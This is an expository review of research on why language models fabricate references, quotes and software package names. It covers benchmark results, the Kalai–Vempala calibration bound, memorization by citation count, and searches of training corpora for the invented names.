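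Topaz and colleagues tested 26 more capable models. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, replaced one reference in each with a placeholder, and asked the models to supply the missing reference. Of the 24,518 answers, 55.4% named no paper that the researchers could find, and 14.9% were correct in every field of the reference. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of answers named no paper they could find, and 31.8% were correct in every field.

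A model can have a low fabrication rate because it knows the literature or because it often declines to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the time. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of its references. The 10.2% figure is the fairer measure of honesty, because under the definition in the first section a model with no source is right to decline. For judging whether a given reference is real, 21.3% is the better guide.

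Many models identified a real paper and then made up some of its authors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave verifiable references in roughly 77% of answers, so an audit that compared only titles would have scored them about the same. But Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7% of those references, and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7%. When the author list was wrong, typically the first author was correct and the coauthors were invented.

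The test may exaggerate how often models invent references in ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was a known fabrication from the published literature, so there may have been no real paper that fit. The prompt also required an identifier, which is hard to recall exactly.

Those 50 passages offer a rare piece of evidence about copying. If models had memorized the published fabrications, the original context should have been a good cue for repeating them. But the models' titles had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the published ones, and just 0.1% of identifiers overlapped. The models were making up new references, not repeating old ones. (Some of the fabrications may have appeared too late for the models to have trained on them, which would make repetition impossible.)

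Models also invent references far more often than scientists did in the papers they learn from. Picazo-Sanchez and Ortiz-Martin (2026), in *Evaluating the Integrity of LLM-Generated Citations*, found eight fabricated references among 127,063 in papers published in 2023, or about one in 16,000. Imitation of the published literature therefore cannot explain why models fabricate 10% or more of their references, although fabrication may be more common on the wider web, and even rare examples could have some influence.

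### Stricter demands and more thinking

Prompts that narrow the choice of sources lead models to invent more citations. Zhao, Tang and Qian gave four older models 144 research questions under five sets of instructions, with no search tool. When they asked Claude Sonnet for five references of any date, 38.1% of the references existed. That share fell to 11.9% when they limited the dates to a window, typically about five years long, that ended in 2025. For GPT-4o, it fell from 23.5% to 1.9%. At most 2.7% of references had a date outside the window, so the models supplied recent years even though they could not recall enough recent papers.

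When the prompt asked for a survey of the literature with eight references, the share of references that existed rose to 47.5% for Claude Sonnet, perhaps because a broad survey leaves room for famous papers, but fell for the two small open models. When the prompt combined the date window, the survey format and an instruction not to claim access to training documents, only 0.5% of GPT-4o's references existed.

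Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, also found more invalid or inconsistent references under stricter citation requirements. With looser prompts, unsupported claims were the more common fault. They tested newer systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, but used only 36 documents across four systems, so the study is best read as weak confirmation.

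Letting a model think for longer helps somewhat. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to suggest 20 relevant references for each of 1,000 papers, again without search. The share they could verify rose from 78.3% at low effort to 84.8% at high effort, and the unresolved share fell from 12.4% to 6.8%. Some unresolved references may be real works missing from the databases used to check them.

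In the biomedical test, by comparison, only 48.1% of GPT-5.5's answers were correct in every field. Mobini and colleagues set an easier task, since they accepted any relevant paper and didn't require an identifier. They also accepted references with some wrong coauthors. A single "hallucination rate" for GPT-5.5 therefore means very little without the task and the scoring rule.

### The newest models and web search

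The clearest results for models from late 2026 come from law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models 500 questions based on Thai court decisions and checked every section of law the models cited against a near-complete database of statutes. It excluded citations that the database could not settle.

| Model, answering from memory | Invented sections |
|---|---|
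| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni 30B-A3B | 53.0% |

These results show that a model can cite thousands of sources from memory without inventing any, but they don't show that the same models would do as well with scholarly references. A section of a law is much easier to cite than a paper, because a model that knows the name of a long statute can pick almost any low number and that section will exist. Most of the inventions across all 33 models (16,209 of 19,815) named a law that does not exist rather than a wrong section of a real one.

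The cited sections that did exist were not always relevant, either. Even with a search tool, only 36% to 61% of the sections that the commercial models cited were among those the court had relied on. Many of the others were related provisions and not necessarily wrong, but checking whether a section exists cannot distinguish a useful extra citation from an irrelevant one.

The search tool nearly eliminated invented citations in models that used it, but several small models rarely or never did. OpenThai 2.0 Legal, which had extra training on Thai legal text, never called the tool and invented 19.4% of the sections it cited.

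A model with web search can still cite a page that never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses that ten models, mostly from 2025 or earlier, gave in answers to research questions were invented. The researchers classified a dead link as invented if the Internet Archive had no copy of the page, and as out of date if it had one. Gaps in the archive cause the same problem as gaps in academic indexes, because a real page that was never saved would look invented.

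More searching did not reliably prevent models from inventing web addresses. "Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its addresses and accounted for most of the agents' invented ones, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%, from 16.0% in GPT-5.1's case.

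A link checker can't detect an unsupported citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces an example through a multi-agent research system. One agent repeated an invented commitment in its notes and attached links that another agent had supplied. Readers who followed the links in the final report would have found real articles that didn't mention the commitment.

### Quotes

Researchers have studied invented quotes less than invented references. Checking a quote is simple only if the source text is available. A program can then search the text for the quoted words, and a reader can judge whether they support the claim.

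Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave fourteen models sections of medical guidelines and required them to support every claim in their answers with an exact quote. Claude Opus 5 never misquoted the guidelines, apart from trivial changes such as capital letters or marked omissions. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 quoted accurately only 69.0% of the time.

Opus 5 attached a verbatim quote to 98.0% of its claims, but an AI judge found that the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. For the best models, the figure was between 72% and 78%. Most of Opus 5's shortfall came from quotes that covered only part of a claim. When the researchers searched the same guidelines for better quotes, they could fully support 85.1% of its claims. So the strongest models can copy quotes reliably from a text they are given, and mainly risk inventing them when they lack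 the text or do not consult it.

The largest study of AI assistants that look up text to answer questions about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, working with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, appeared in 31% of answers, and hallucinated details or outdated information appeared in 20%, with some answers having both. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

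The 31% includes answers that fail to name a source, so it is not a rate of altered quotations. The study examined the accuracy of direct quotes separately. The figures are also more than a year old. In its press release, the EBU (2025) said it hoped to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but it was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

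Steven Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude for research on *The Future of Truth*, a May 2026 book about how AI affects the concept of truth. Within a week of publication, the New York Times asked about several suspicious quotes, and Rosenbaum confirmed that AI tools had made them up or misattributed them.

The errors were of different kinds, and a good test would score them separately. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett objected that a quote misrepresented her views. A quote from the philosopher Lee McIntyre included several invented words, but he said it did not misrepresent him. Meredith Broussard had said the words attributed to her, but in a radio interview, not in the book that Rosenbaum cited. A check for the exact words would catch the first two errors but might miss the third unless it also checked the source. Rosenbaum's book had gone to a fact-checker, so the case suggests that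 ordinary checks can miss invented quotes, though it doesn't show how common they are.

Software can alter a quote that a writer copied correctly. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tested 11 commercial tools that reword AI text to make it seem human-written. None preserved more than 4 of 15 quoted passages word for word. Only 6 of the 15 were statements by named people, and some of the rest were sample lines, including two placeholder achievements from a cover-letter template. Rewording a named person's statement inside quotation marks creates a false quote, whereas changing the template is harmless.

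Automated checkers are better at finding nonexistent sources than false quotes. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested AI agents on errors in legal documents. All but one of the models found over 80% of the nonexistent cases. GPT-5 also found over 80% of the misquotes and misrepresented rulings, but weaker models found only about half. None could reliably detect wrong page numbers, partly because the correct ones are often available only in subscription databases.

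### False citations in the prompt

Some researchers have put false citations into prompts to see how models respond. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis and Clustering*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) gave models false claims, such as that the Backstreet Boys formed in 1998, with or without a made-up attribution such as "Experts at PopCulture.com claim". With a randomly chosen source, the share of hallucinated answers rose from 24.0% to 63.6% for GPT-4o-mini, from 34.6% to 53.3% for Mistral-7B and from 62.5% to 77.9% for Falcon-7B.

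Those increases are large, but the measurement was rough. Another model, GPT-4.1, labelled the answers, and it had been right only 75.2% of the time on an existing test of this skill. It also had no internet access, so it could not check whether a cited source contained the claim.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on both true and false claims, with both real and fabricated citations. When the claim was false, adding a fabricated citation reduced the error rate by 6.5 to 13.9 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. It increased the error rate by up to 4.6 points in two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, and made no clear difference in DeepSeek V3.2.

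When the claim was true, a fabricated citation increased errors in all seven models, by 3.2 to 22.3 points. Khurana and colleagues interpret this as a failure of reasoning under the pressure of authority. But the three models that became more accurate about false claims also had the three largest increases in errors about true ones. It seems more likely that a strange citation made these models doubt any claim that came with it, true or false. Journal prestige had no consistent effect, which also counts against simple deference to authority.

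Reading a false source in a prompt differs from training on one. A prompt affects only the current conversation and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The model can also reject the source, as some of these models apparently did, whereas during pretraining it learns to predict the false citation however implausible it is. But a false citation is much more prominent in a prompt than in a training corpus of trillions of words. The prompt experiments also measured whether models answered correctly about a claim, not whether they later invented sources. They are evidence of how far models rely on citations that users supply, and a model could reject other people's false citations but still make up its own.

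## Would a model trained only on accurate text still invent sources?

A model trained only on accurate text would almost certainly still invent sources, at least before post-training. It learns what an attribution looks like long before it learns who said what, so it can give a plausible but wrong name. False text might make invented sources more common. The theory gives a minimum rate of invention for accurate training data, but doesn't estimate how much false text adds to it.

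### How a model fills in an attribution

Many news articles contain a phrase of the form "According to Dr. [name] of [institution]". The words "According to Dr." and "of" are the same every time, so a model is trained to predict them many times, but each particular name and institution is rare.

In pretraining, the loss on each token is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives "of" a probability of 0.9 and "of" comes next, the loss is only 0.15 bits. Suppose the training text names 1,000 doctors, spread evenly over 500 institutions, and each institution is a single token. A model that has learned the pattern but nothing about individual doctors can do no better than give every institution a probability of 1/500, which results in a loss of about 9 bits.

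The model generates its own text from the same probabilities. When it attributes a statement to a doctor, it has to make up the statement. If it also picks the doctor and then the institution at random, it will pair them correctly about once in 500 attempts. In the other 499, it will credit the statement to someone who does not work at the named institution, even though every sentence it was trained on was true.

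A 9-bit penalty is large, so training pushes the model towards learning which doctor works where. But the model can learn this only from text that mentions the doctor, and if the only mention is one quote in a local paper, it has a single example to learn from.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed this order of learning directly in small models trained on artificial biographies. Each biography gave a fictional person's birthplace, university, employer and three other attributes. The biographies never contradicted one another, so the training text had no errors within its fictional setting. The models first learned how common each value was, for example which universities appeared most often. Their performance then plateaued at the level of an ideal model that captures these frequencies but nothing about any individual. They learned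 to connect people with their own attributes only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

Changes in the models' attention, the mechanism by which they draw on earlier words, fit this account. Early in training, the models relied mostly on the words that showed what kind of value came next, such as "currently works for", and very little on the person's name. They relied more on the name as the flat period went on.

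Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on people who were absent from the training text. The models confidently predicted wrong values for these people, when the best response would have been to give each possible value a probability matching its overall frequency. These confident errors began at the same time as the models started to learn about the people in the training text. The models were less confident about the absent people than about those in the training text, so they had some information that could have helped them make less confident predictions. The experiment used very small models and personal details instead of citations, but it shows that models can confidently invent details without any false training text.

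Chatbots give similar answers about real people. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports how three chatbots answered when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005), Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007), and ChatGPT gave a third title, with the year 2002. None had the right title or year, but all three titles are plausible for a computer science dissertation.

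### A minimum rate of invention

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model which predicts text well has to invent some facts. Their theorem concerns "factoids", plausible pieces of information that are either true or false and that no general rule can settle. Their main example is what a named person ate for lunch, where and why. Arithmetic doesn't count, because a model can learn its rules. For at least 99% of possible training sets,

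hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids ÷ false factoids) − 7/√*n*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | The probability that a factoid the model generates is false |
| *n* | The number of training documents, each containing at most one factoid |
| Monofact rate | The number of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, divided by *n* |
| Miscalibration | The distance between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, from 0 to 1 |
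| True and false factoids | How many plausible factoids of each kind there are, whether or not anyone has written them down |

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the factoids to which it gives the same probability occur, on average, that often in real text. Miscalibration is the sum, over all such groups of factoids, of the gaps between the model's probability and the average frequency in real text.

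The monofact rate comes from a method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 mentions of published works, and we want the chance that the next mention will be of a work not yet in the corpus. We can estimate it by removing one mention at random and checking whether the same work appears among the other 9,999. The work will be missing only if it appeared once in the corpus. So if 2,000 of the mentions are of works that appear only once, the chance that the next mention is of a new work is about 0.20.

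A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to references that weren't in its training data. It can't distinguish the real ones from the invented ones, and there are vastly more plausible combinations of author, title and journal than real papers, so almost all of that 20% goes to works that don't exist. When the model writes its own references, about one in five will be invented.

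With a miscalibration of 0.05, the minimum falls to about 0.15 before the last two terms of the formula are subtracted. The ratio of true to false references is tiny, but 7/√*n* is 0.07 with 10,000 mentions, so the theorem guarantees a rate of only about 0.08. With a million mentions and the same monofact rate, 7/√*n* shrinks to 0.007 and the guaranteed rate rises to about 0.14.

A model can avoid inventing references by repeating only those in its training data. But it then gives no probability to the 20% of future mentions that will be new, so it predicts text less well. Its miscalibration is about 0.20, which lowers the minimum rate of invented references to zero.

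Pretraining discourages a model from inventing less if that makes its predictions worse. Kalai and colleagues show that if a base model gave too little total probability to the responses it rates as unlikely, it could lower its training penalty by scaling those probabilities up. Post-training can make a model invent less even if its predictions get worse. For example, a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly miscalibrated. The theorem therefore applies to base models and doesn't conflict with the near-perfect record of some late-2026 assistants at citing Thai law.

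The bound would be hard to tighten in general. Kalai and Vempala describe an artificial model that memorizes every fact in its training data and, at a rate equal to the monofact rate, outputs a random factoid it has not seen. This model is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate. It would be useless as a chatbot, but it shows that prediction alone doesn't force a higher hallucination rate.

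Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions but can decline to answer. They count the questions that the training data answers exactly once, not treating "I don't know" as an answer. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) investigates this relationship in experiments.

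### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that every factoid in the training data is true. It also assumes that documents are independent random draws from an unchanging source, that there is no prompt, that false factoids greatly outnumber true ones, and that all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true.

Because the theorem assumes error-free data, it shows that accurate text alone is not enough to prevent invention. But it doesn't show how much errors in the data matter, because it includes no comparison with a model trained on less accurate text. Kalai and Vempala say they could drop the assumption with some extra notation and get the same minimum hallucination rate. This shows that the minimum also applies when the data contains errors, but those errors could still raise the rate above it. Kalai and colleagues expect "even higher error rates" from realistic data and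 list "garbage in, garbage out" as a separate cause of errors, but they don't analyze it formally because they consider the point self-evident.

The formal definition of "fact" doesn't help here either. Das and Srivastava (2026) explain in *Innovation* that the framework counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training data can produce it. If that source is the web, the nonexistent article by Van der Geer counts as a fact, and a model that cites it isn't hallucinating.

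A rough calculation suggests how much false references in training data would increase a model's own false references if only their number mattered. In the example above, replacing 100 mentions of well-known works with 100 different invented references would raise the monofact rate from 0.20 to 0.21, because each invention occurs once. The model may also copy the inventions, which make up 1% of its training data. Together these effects would raise the share of false references in its output by around two percentage points. For papers from 2023, in which about one reference in 16,000 was fabricated, the same calculation gives an increase close to zero.

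This calculation leaves out the possibility that worries people most, which is that training on invented references teaches a model a general habit of inventing them. If it did, a small number of such references could have a large effect. The theorem neither rules this out nor makes it likely, because it doesn't cover how a model generalizes from false examples.

Das and Srivastava define a model's innovation rate as the probability it assigns to statements outside its training data. They show that, under the assumptions about unseen statements, a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone doesn't solve the problem. A model limited to references in its training data wouldn't invent any, but it could still attach them to the wrong claims.

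The argument's weak point is its assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Real references have patterns. A journal's volume numbers rise with the year, and most researchers stay in one field. A model that learned these patterns would guess better than chance. It would still rarely guess the exact title of a paper it had never encountered, so the conclusion probably holds for titles even if it overestimates errors in volume numbers.

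Another branch of theory does examine false examples. An opponent secretly picks a set of valid strings from a known collection of such sets and reveals its members one at a time. From some point on, a program must produce only valid strings that it has not seen. Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* that for some collections, a program can do this by a deadline fixed in advance if all the examples are valid, but cannot meet any such deadline if the opponent may include even one invalid string. In related work they cite, the opponent may include infinitely many invalid strings, and success is possible for every countable collection only if the invalid share of the examples shrinks to zero.

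These results show that even a few false examples can matter in principle. However, they concern worst-case opponents and some very artificial collections, and a web corpus isn't designed to defeat the model. They provide no estimate for a real model and don't cover citations specifically.

### Do models recall well-known papers better?

Kalai and Vempala doubt that their theorem explains invented references. Authors want people to read their papers, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on a CV, a university page and in several indexes. If most works appear repeatedly, the monofact rate for references is low, and the 0.20 in the example is probably too high. They suspect the cause is limited capacity, because a model has to store many kinds of information besides article titles.

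The theorem seems to fit quotes better than references. A shopkeeper's remark to a local reporter may appear in only one article, much like the lunch in Kalai and Vempala's example. If so, even a very large model trained on accurate news would tend to invent quotes when working from memory, though its references could become much more accurate with size.

If a shortage of mentions causes invented references, models should do better with famous papers. Niimi (2025) tested this in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* by asking GPT-4.1, without web search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 were to real papers but had some details wrong, and 17 were invented.

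Niimi split the references at the median citation count, 818, and found that those above it were more accurate. The comparison is partly circular, because a nonexistent paper has few if any citations and so normally falls in the lower group. The averages imply that at least 14 of the 17 invented references were in that group.

A second analysis avoids this problem by including only the references to real papers, of which there were 81. It scored each one's similarity to the correct reference, with 1 as a perfect match. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75), and a tenfold increase in citations went with a rise of about 0.2 in similarity. Niimi concludes that GPT-4.1 reproduces references almost verbatim once a paper has more than about 1,000 citations.

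Having more than 1,000 citations seems to make near-verbatim recall of a paper's reference common, but doesn't guarantee it. In a longer analysis of the same 100 references, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) puts the threshold at 1,248 citations, the lowest count among the near-perfect references. Some references to papers with far more citations were still wrong. For a paper on retrieval-augmented generation with 12,218 citations, GPT-4.1 gave the right title and first author but the wrong year, venue, volume and pages.

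In the 68 partly wrong references from the longer analysis, the model's accuracy on titles and first authors improves steadily from fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journal names are almost always wrong until a paper has around 1,000 citations. This fits the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, in which models often got the first author right and invented the rest. The pattern also makes sense if exposure matters, because people often mention a paper by its title and first author, while the full author list rarely appears outside reference lists.

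Publication years showed no relationship with citation counts (r = 0.04). Niimi suggests that the model picks a year when the topic was popular instead of recalling the paper's year. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4.1 copied a placeholder year from the prompt, which asked for recent papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. All four faulty references that Niimi prints as examples are dated 2023, though the real papers appeared between 2020 and 2022.

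A paper's fame can even cause errors. GPT-4.1 invented a paper called "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" and credited it to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. Goodfellow's team wrote two very widely cited papers with nearly identical titles, and other researchers have written surveys of the subject. The model seems to have blended these works.

GPT-4.1 had done something similar when asked for marketing papers about a method of ranking customers. It gave an article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". The first two surnames in the citation belong to real researchers who have published together, the opening words of the title come from a real paper by other people, and the journal exists. The rest of the title and the numerical details are made up.

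The paper closest to the blended Goodfellow reference has 19,612 citations, so it is not a one-time fact. Errors like this support the suspicion that models also invent references because they store similar records imperfectly. Both explanations could apply even if all the training text were accurate. But the evidence comes from 100 references generated by one model in one field, and citation counts are only a rough guide to how often a paper appears in a corpus. Niimi had no access to GPT-4.1's training data, so he couldn't check whether false references in it made any difference.

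### What templates add

Models copy forms from their training data. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) defines a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech that recurs often in a set of texts. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share a template (article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun), though they have only the word "a" in common.

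The researchers checked whether the templates in text written by a model called OLMo were among the most common sequences in a sample of its pretraining data. According to the abstract, 76% of templates in the model's text were in that data, compared with 35% for human-written text. In the body of the paper, the figures are 75% and 34%, and the lower one is for random sequences that aren't templates. This makes the gap less impressive, because templates are frequent by definition and we would expect to find them in any large collection of text more often than random sequences.

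The timing is better evidence that models learn these forms during pretraining. At its first saved checkpoint, after only 4 billion tokens and before any post-training, OLMo was already much better at predicting text that fitted the templates than other text.

One example comes very close to slot filling. Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo the beginnings of passages from its training data and compared its continuations with the originals. One original was a property listing that gave average industrial rents of $5.94 and $5.63 per square foot for a place called Peterson. The model reproduced the wording almost exactly but put both rents at $13.92, so it had memorized the template but not the numbers. The same process could turn a memorized press release into one with an invented spokesperson, though this example involved false rents rather than a false source.

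A model can also respond to a question's form instead of its meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) give the example that a model may answer "France" when asked "Where is Paris undefined?" To study this under controlled conditions, they further trained three versions of OLMo-2 on facts from Wikipedia, with a separate sentence template for each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author.

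| Test of the further-trained models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Template from training | 0.92–0.94 |
| Same template, with words of opposite meaning | 0.90–0.93 |
| Same template, with random words | 0.13–0.24 |
| Template that belonged to another type of fact | 0.40–0.51 |

The second row is weaker evidence against the models than it appears. The templates were deliberately vague, such as one thing having "a fundamental association" with another, so a model could score well just by recalling which two names go together. The last row is stronger evidence, because accuracy falls by about half even though the pairs of names are the same and the wording is equally vague. The models had tied what they knew to sentence structure. Shaib and colleagues also found signs of this in models without the extra training. For example, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on a sentiment task fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when the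 question used another task's template.

Templates may also teach models a habit of filling slots with inventions, but this is a conjecture. None of these experiments measured invented sources, and the controlled one changed the models after pretraining. Ordinary sentences have slots too, so templated pages would have to produce a stronger habit than normal prose does. They might, because everything on such a page is predictable except the value in the slot, and a model trained on thousands of these pages learns that something specific always goes there. Text with the slot still empty, such as "[Your Name]", doesn't train the model to choose a value.

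Templated pages might also contribute, even when they are accurate. Zucchet and colleagues note that models need to see a fact in varied wording to acquire usable knowledge of it, rather than just memorize a sentence. A model trained on an accurate directory that lists each doctor once, in the same fixed wording, may therefore learn the format of the entries well but learn little about the doctors.

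## Can invented names be found in the training data?

Researchers searched web corpora for the names of software packages that models had apparently invented, and found between 38% and 72% of them, including placeholders such as "your_module". But some of those names were not inventions, and a name's presence in a corpus doesn't show that the model learned it there. Invented meetings between historical figures had almost no basis in the corpora. Nobody appears to have published a similar search for invented references.

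### Placeholders among invented packages

The closest direct evidence on placeholder text comes from Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*. They gave 14 models 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks, checked the answers automatically and searched training corpora for some of the errors, which they sorted into three types.

| Type | What the training corpus contains |
|---|---|
| A | The correct fact |
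| B | An incorrect fact, or a fact that the model took out of context |
| C | Neither |

An error can be both type A and type B. A corpus might contain news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that claim he was born in Kenya.

One of the tasks was to write Python programs that solve problems from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask for help. Such programs usually begin by importing packages, which are collections of other people's code. Ravichander and colleagues looked up each imported name in the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public catalogue, then in Python's own documentation. If neither listed the name, they counted it as hallucinated. They then searched a corpus for each model's hallucinated names, counting each name once.

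| Model | Corpus searched | Names found | Examples of hallucinated names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma | 28 of 73 (38%) | your_project_directory, cryptomath |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) | my_class, rest_framework |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) | container, pythoncom |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) | my_class, clickhouse_client |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) | your_module, win32com |
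| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) | yourapp, pythoncom |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) | external_library, pybullet_data |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) | old_module, win32com |

Like the Van der Geer reference, a placeholder such as "your_module" is harmless in its original setting but can become an error elsewhere. A tutorial might include the line "from your_module import your_function" and tell readers to substitute the name of their own file. During pretraining, the model learns that "your_module" is likely to follow "from". When a user later asks for a complete program, the model may write the same line, and the program fails because the user has no file with that name.

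The model may also have used the placeholder correctly by telling the user to replace it. The automatic check covered only the import statement, so it would have counted this as a hallucination too. Ravichander and colleagues don't report how many of the names were placeholders.

Even after removing template placeholders, Churilov (2026) found in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names from five recent models did not exist.

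Some other names in the table are correct imports. A Python package can have one name in the catalogue and another in import statements. For example, programmers install "djangorestframework" but import "rest_framework", and the package "pywin32" provides both "win32com" and "pythoncom".

Ravichander and colleagues noticed this problem when they read documents that matched five names per model. They also found names of files within a larger project, of packages no longer in use, and of parts of other packages, as well as names from programs in other languages.

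Churilov had made the same mistake in earlier versions of the study. Correcting it removed between 144 and 207 supposed hallucinations per model, and this and smaller corrections together lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. A similar correction to the HALoGEN figures would probably reduce the share of names found in the corpora, because tutorials contain many correct import names.

The choice of corpus is another weakness. OLMo was the only model tested whose developers had published its training data, so the researchers used C4 and OpenWebText as stand-ins for the other models' data. The real corpora were probably much larger and may contain names that the stand-ins lack. The counts are also small. The 72% for Llama-3-70B is based on only 29 names, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 54% to 85%.

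More basically, we don't know how many names would match by chance. "Container" is an ordinary English word, so it occurs in C4 whether or not any page imports a package called that. Ravichander and colleagues report no comparison with equally plausible names that the models did not produce, such as "my_handler". If a third of those were also in Dolma, finding 38% of OLMo's names there would mean very little.

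Different models invent the same names, which is better evidence for a shared source. Churilov found 104 nonexistent packages that all five models had suggested. These make up less than 5% of the distinct hallucinated names but about 42% of all hallucinated mentions. One possible explanation is that the models were trained on the same tutorials, some of which refer to a package by an informal name.

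But models could also arrive at the same wrong name by applying the same rule. The web framework Ember has modules with names such as "@ember/service", which look like separate packages but come only as part of the main package. A model that has learned the usual naming pattern may tell users to install them. Over half of the 104 names also differ from a real package's name by only one character. Churilov had no access to the training data and could not tell these explanations apart.

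### Errors with no false source

Ravichander and colleagues also asked models about famous meetings between people who could not have met, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. When they asked about Joan Rivers and Irene Stefani, Falcon-40B's output described the two working on a television show together in the early 1960s and later writing a play.

For each of three models, including OLMo, the researchers took 100 invented meetings and searched for documents that mentioned both people. They rarely found any, even though an alphabetical list of famous people would have counted as a possible source, so the models almost certainly made up most of these meetings. However, the prompts presented the meetings as real, so the result shows how models elaborate on a user's false premise. They may behave differently when they introduce a false claim themselves.

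In another task, the researchers asked whether any US senator had represented a particular state and attended a particular college, choosing combinations for which the answer was always no. Models often named a senator anyway. When Llama models did this, C4 commonly contained a Wikipedia article with that senator's real education. If their actual training data did too, removing false text would not have prevented these errors.

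One reason a model may get a fact wrong when its training data has the right answer is that it stores the fact but fails to use it. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, tested OLMo 2 models on multiple-choice questions about subjects whose names occur exactly once in the pretraining corpus. The models answered correctly only about half the time. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activity scored 84%, which suggests that they had retained more than their answers showed. The gap between the two scores was smaller in larger models.

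Whether researchers find a source also depends on what they search for. Ravichander and colleagues searched pretraining data for 49 terms that models had hallucinated when simplifying texts, and found 65% of them. They also took about 20 facts that OLMo had added to summaries and that were specific enough to check, read ten relevant documents for each, and found no support for any. The tasks differ, but part of the reason is surely that a word is much easier to find than a claim. A package name is a single word, whereas a fabricated citation is a claim that connects authors, a title, a journal and a year.

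### Phrases, quotes and references

Researchers have traced at least one meaningless phrase, "vegetative electron microscopy", to its likely origin (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025, *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*). Software that digitized two papers from the 1950s joined a word in one column to words in the next. The phrase later appeared in Iranian papers, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

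The researchers gave several models passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The researchers concluded from what is known about the three models' training data that GPT-3 most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl. That is plausible, but GPT-3 is also over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and may have memorized more. These passages are also a strong cue, so the test is evidence only of verbatim repetition, not of a general habit.

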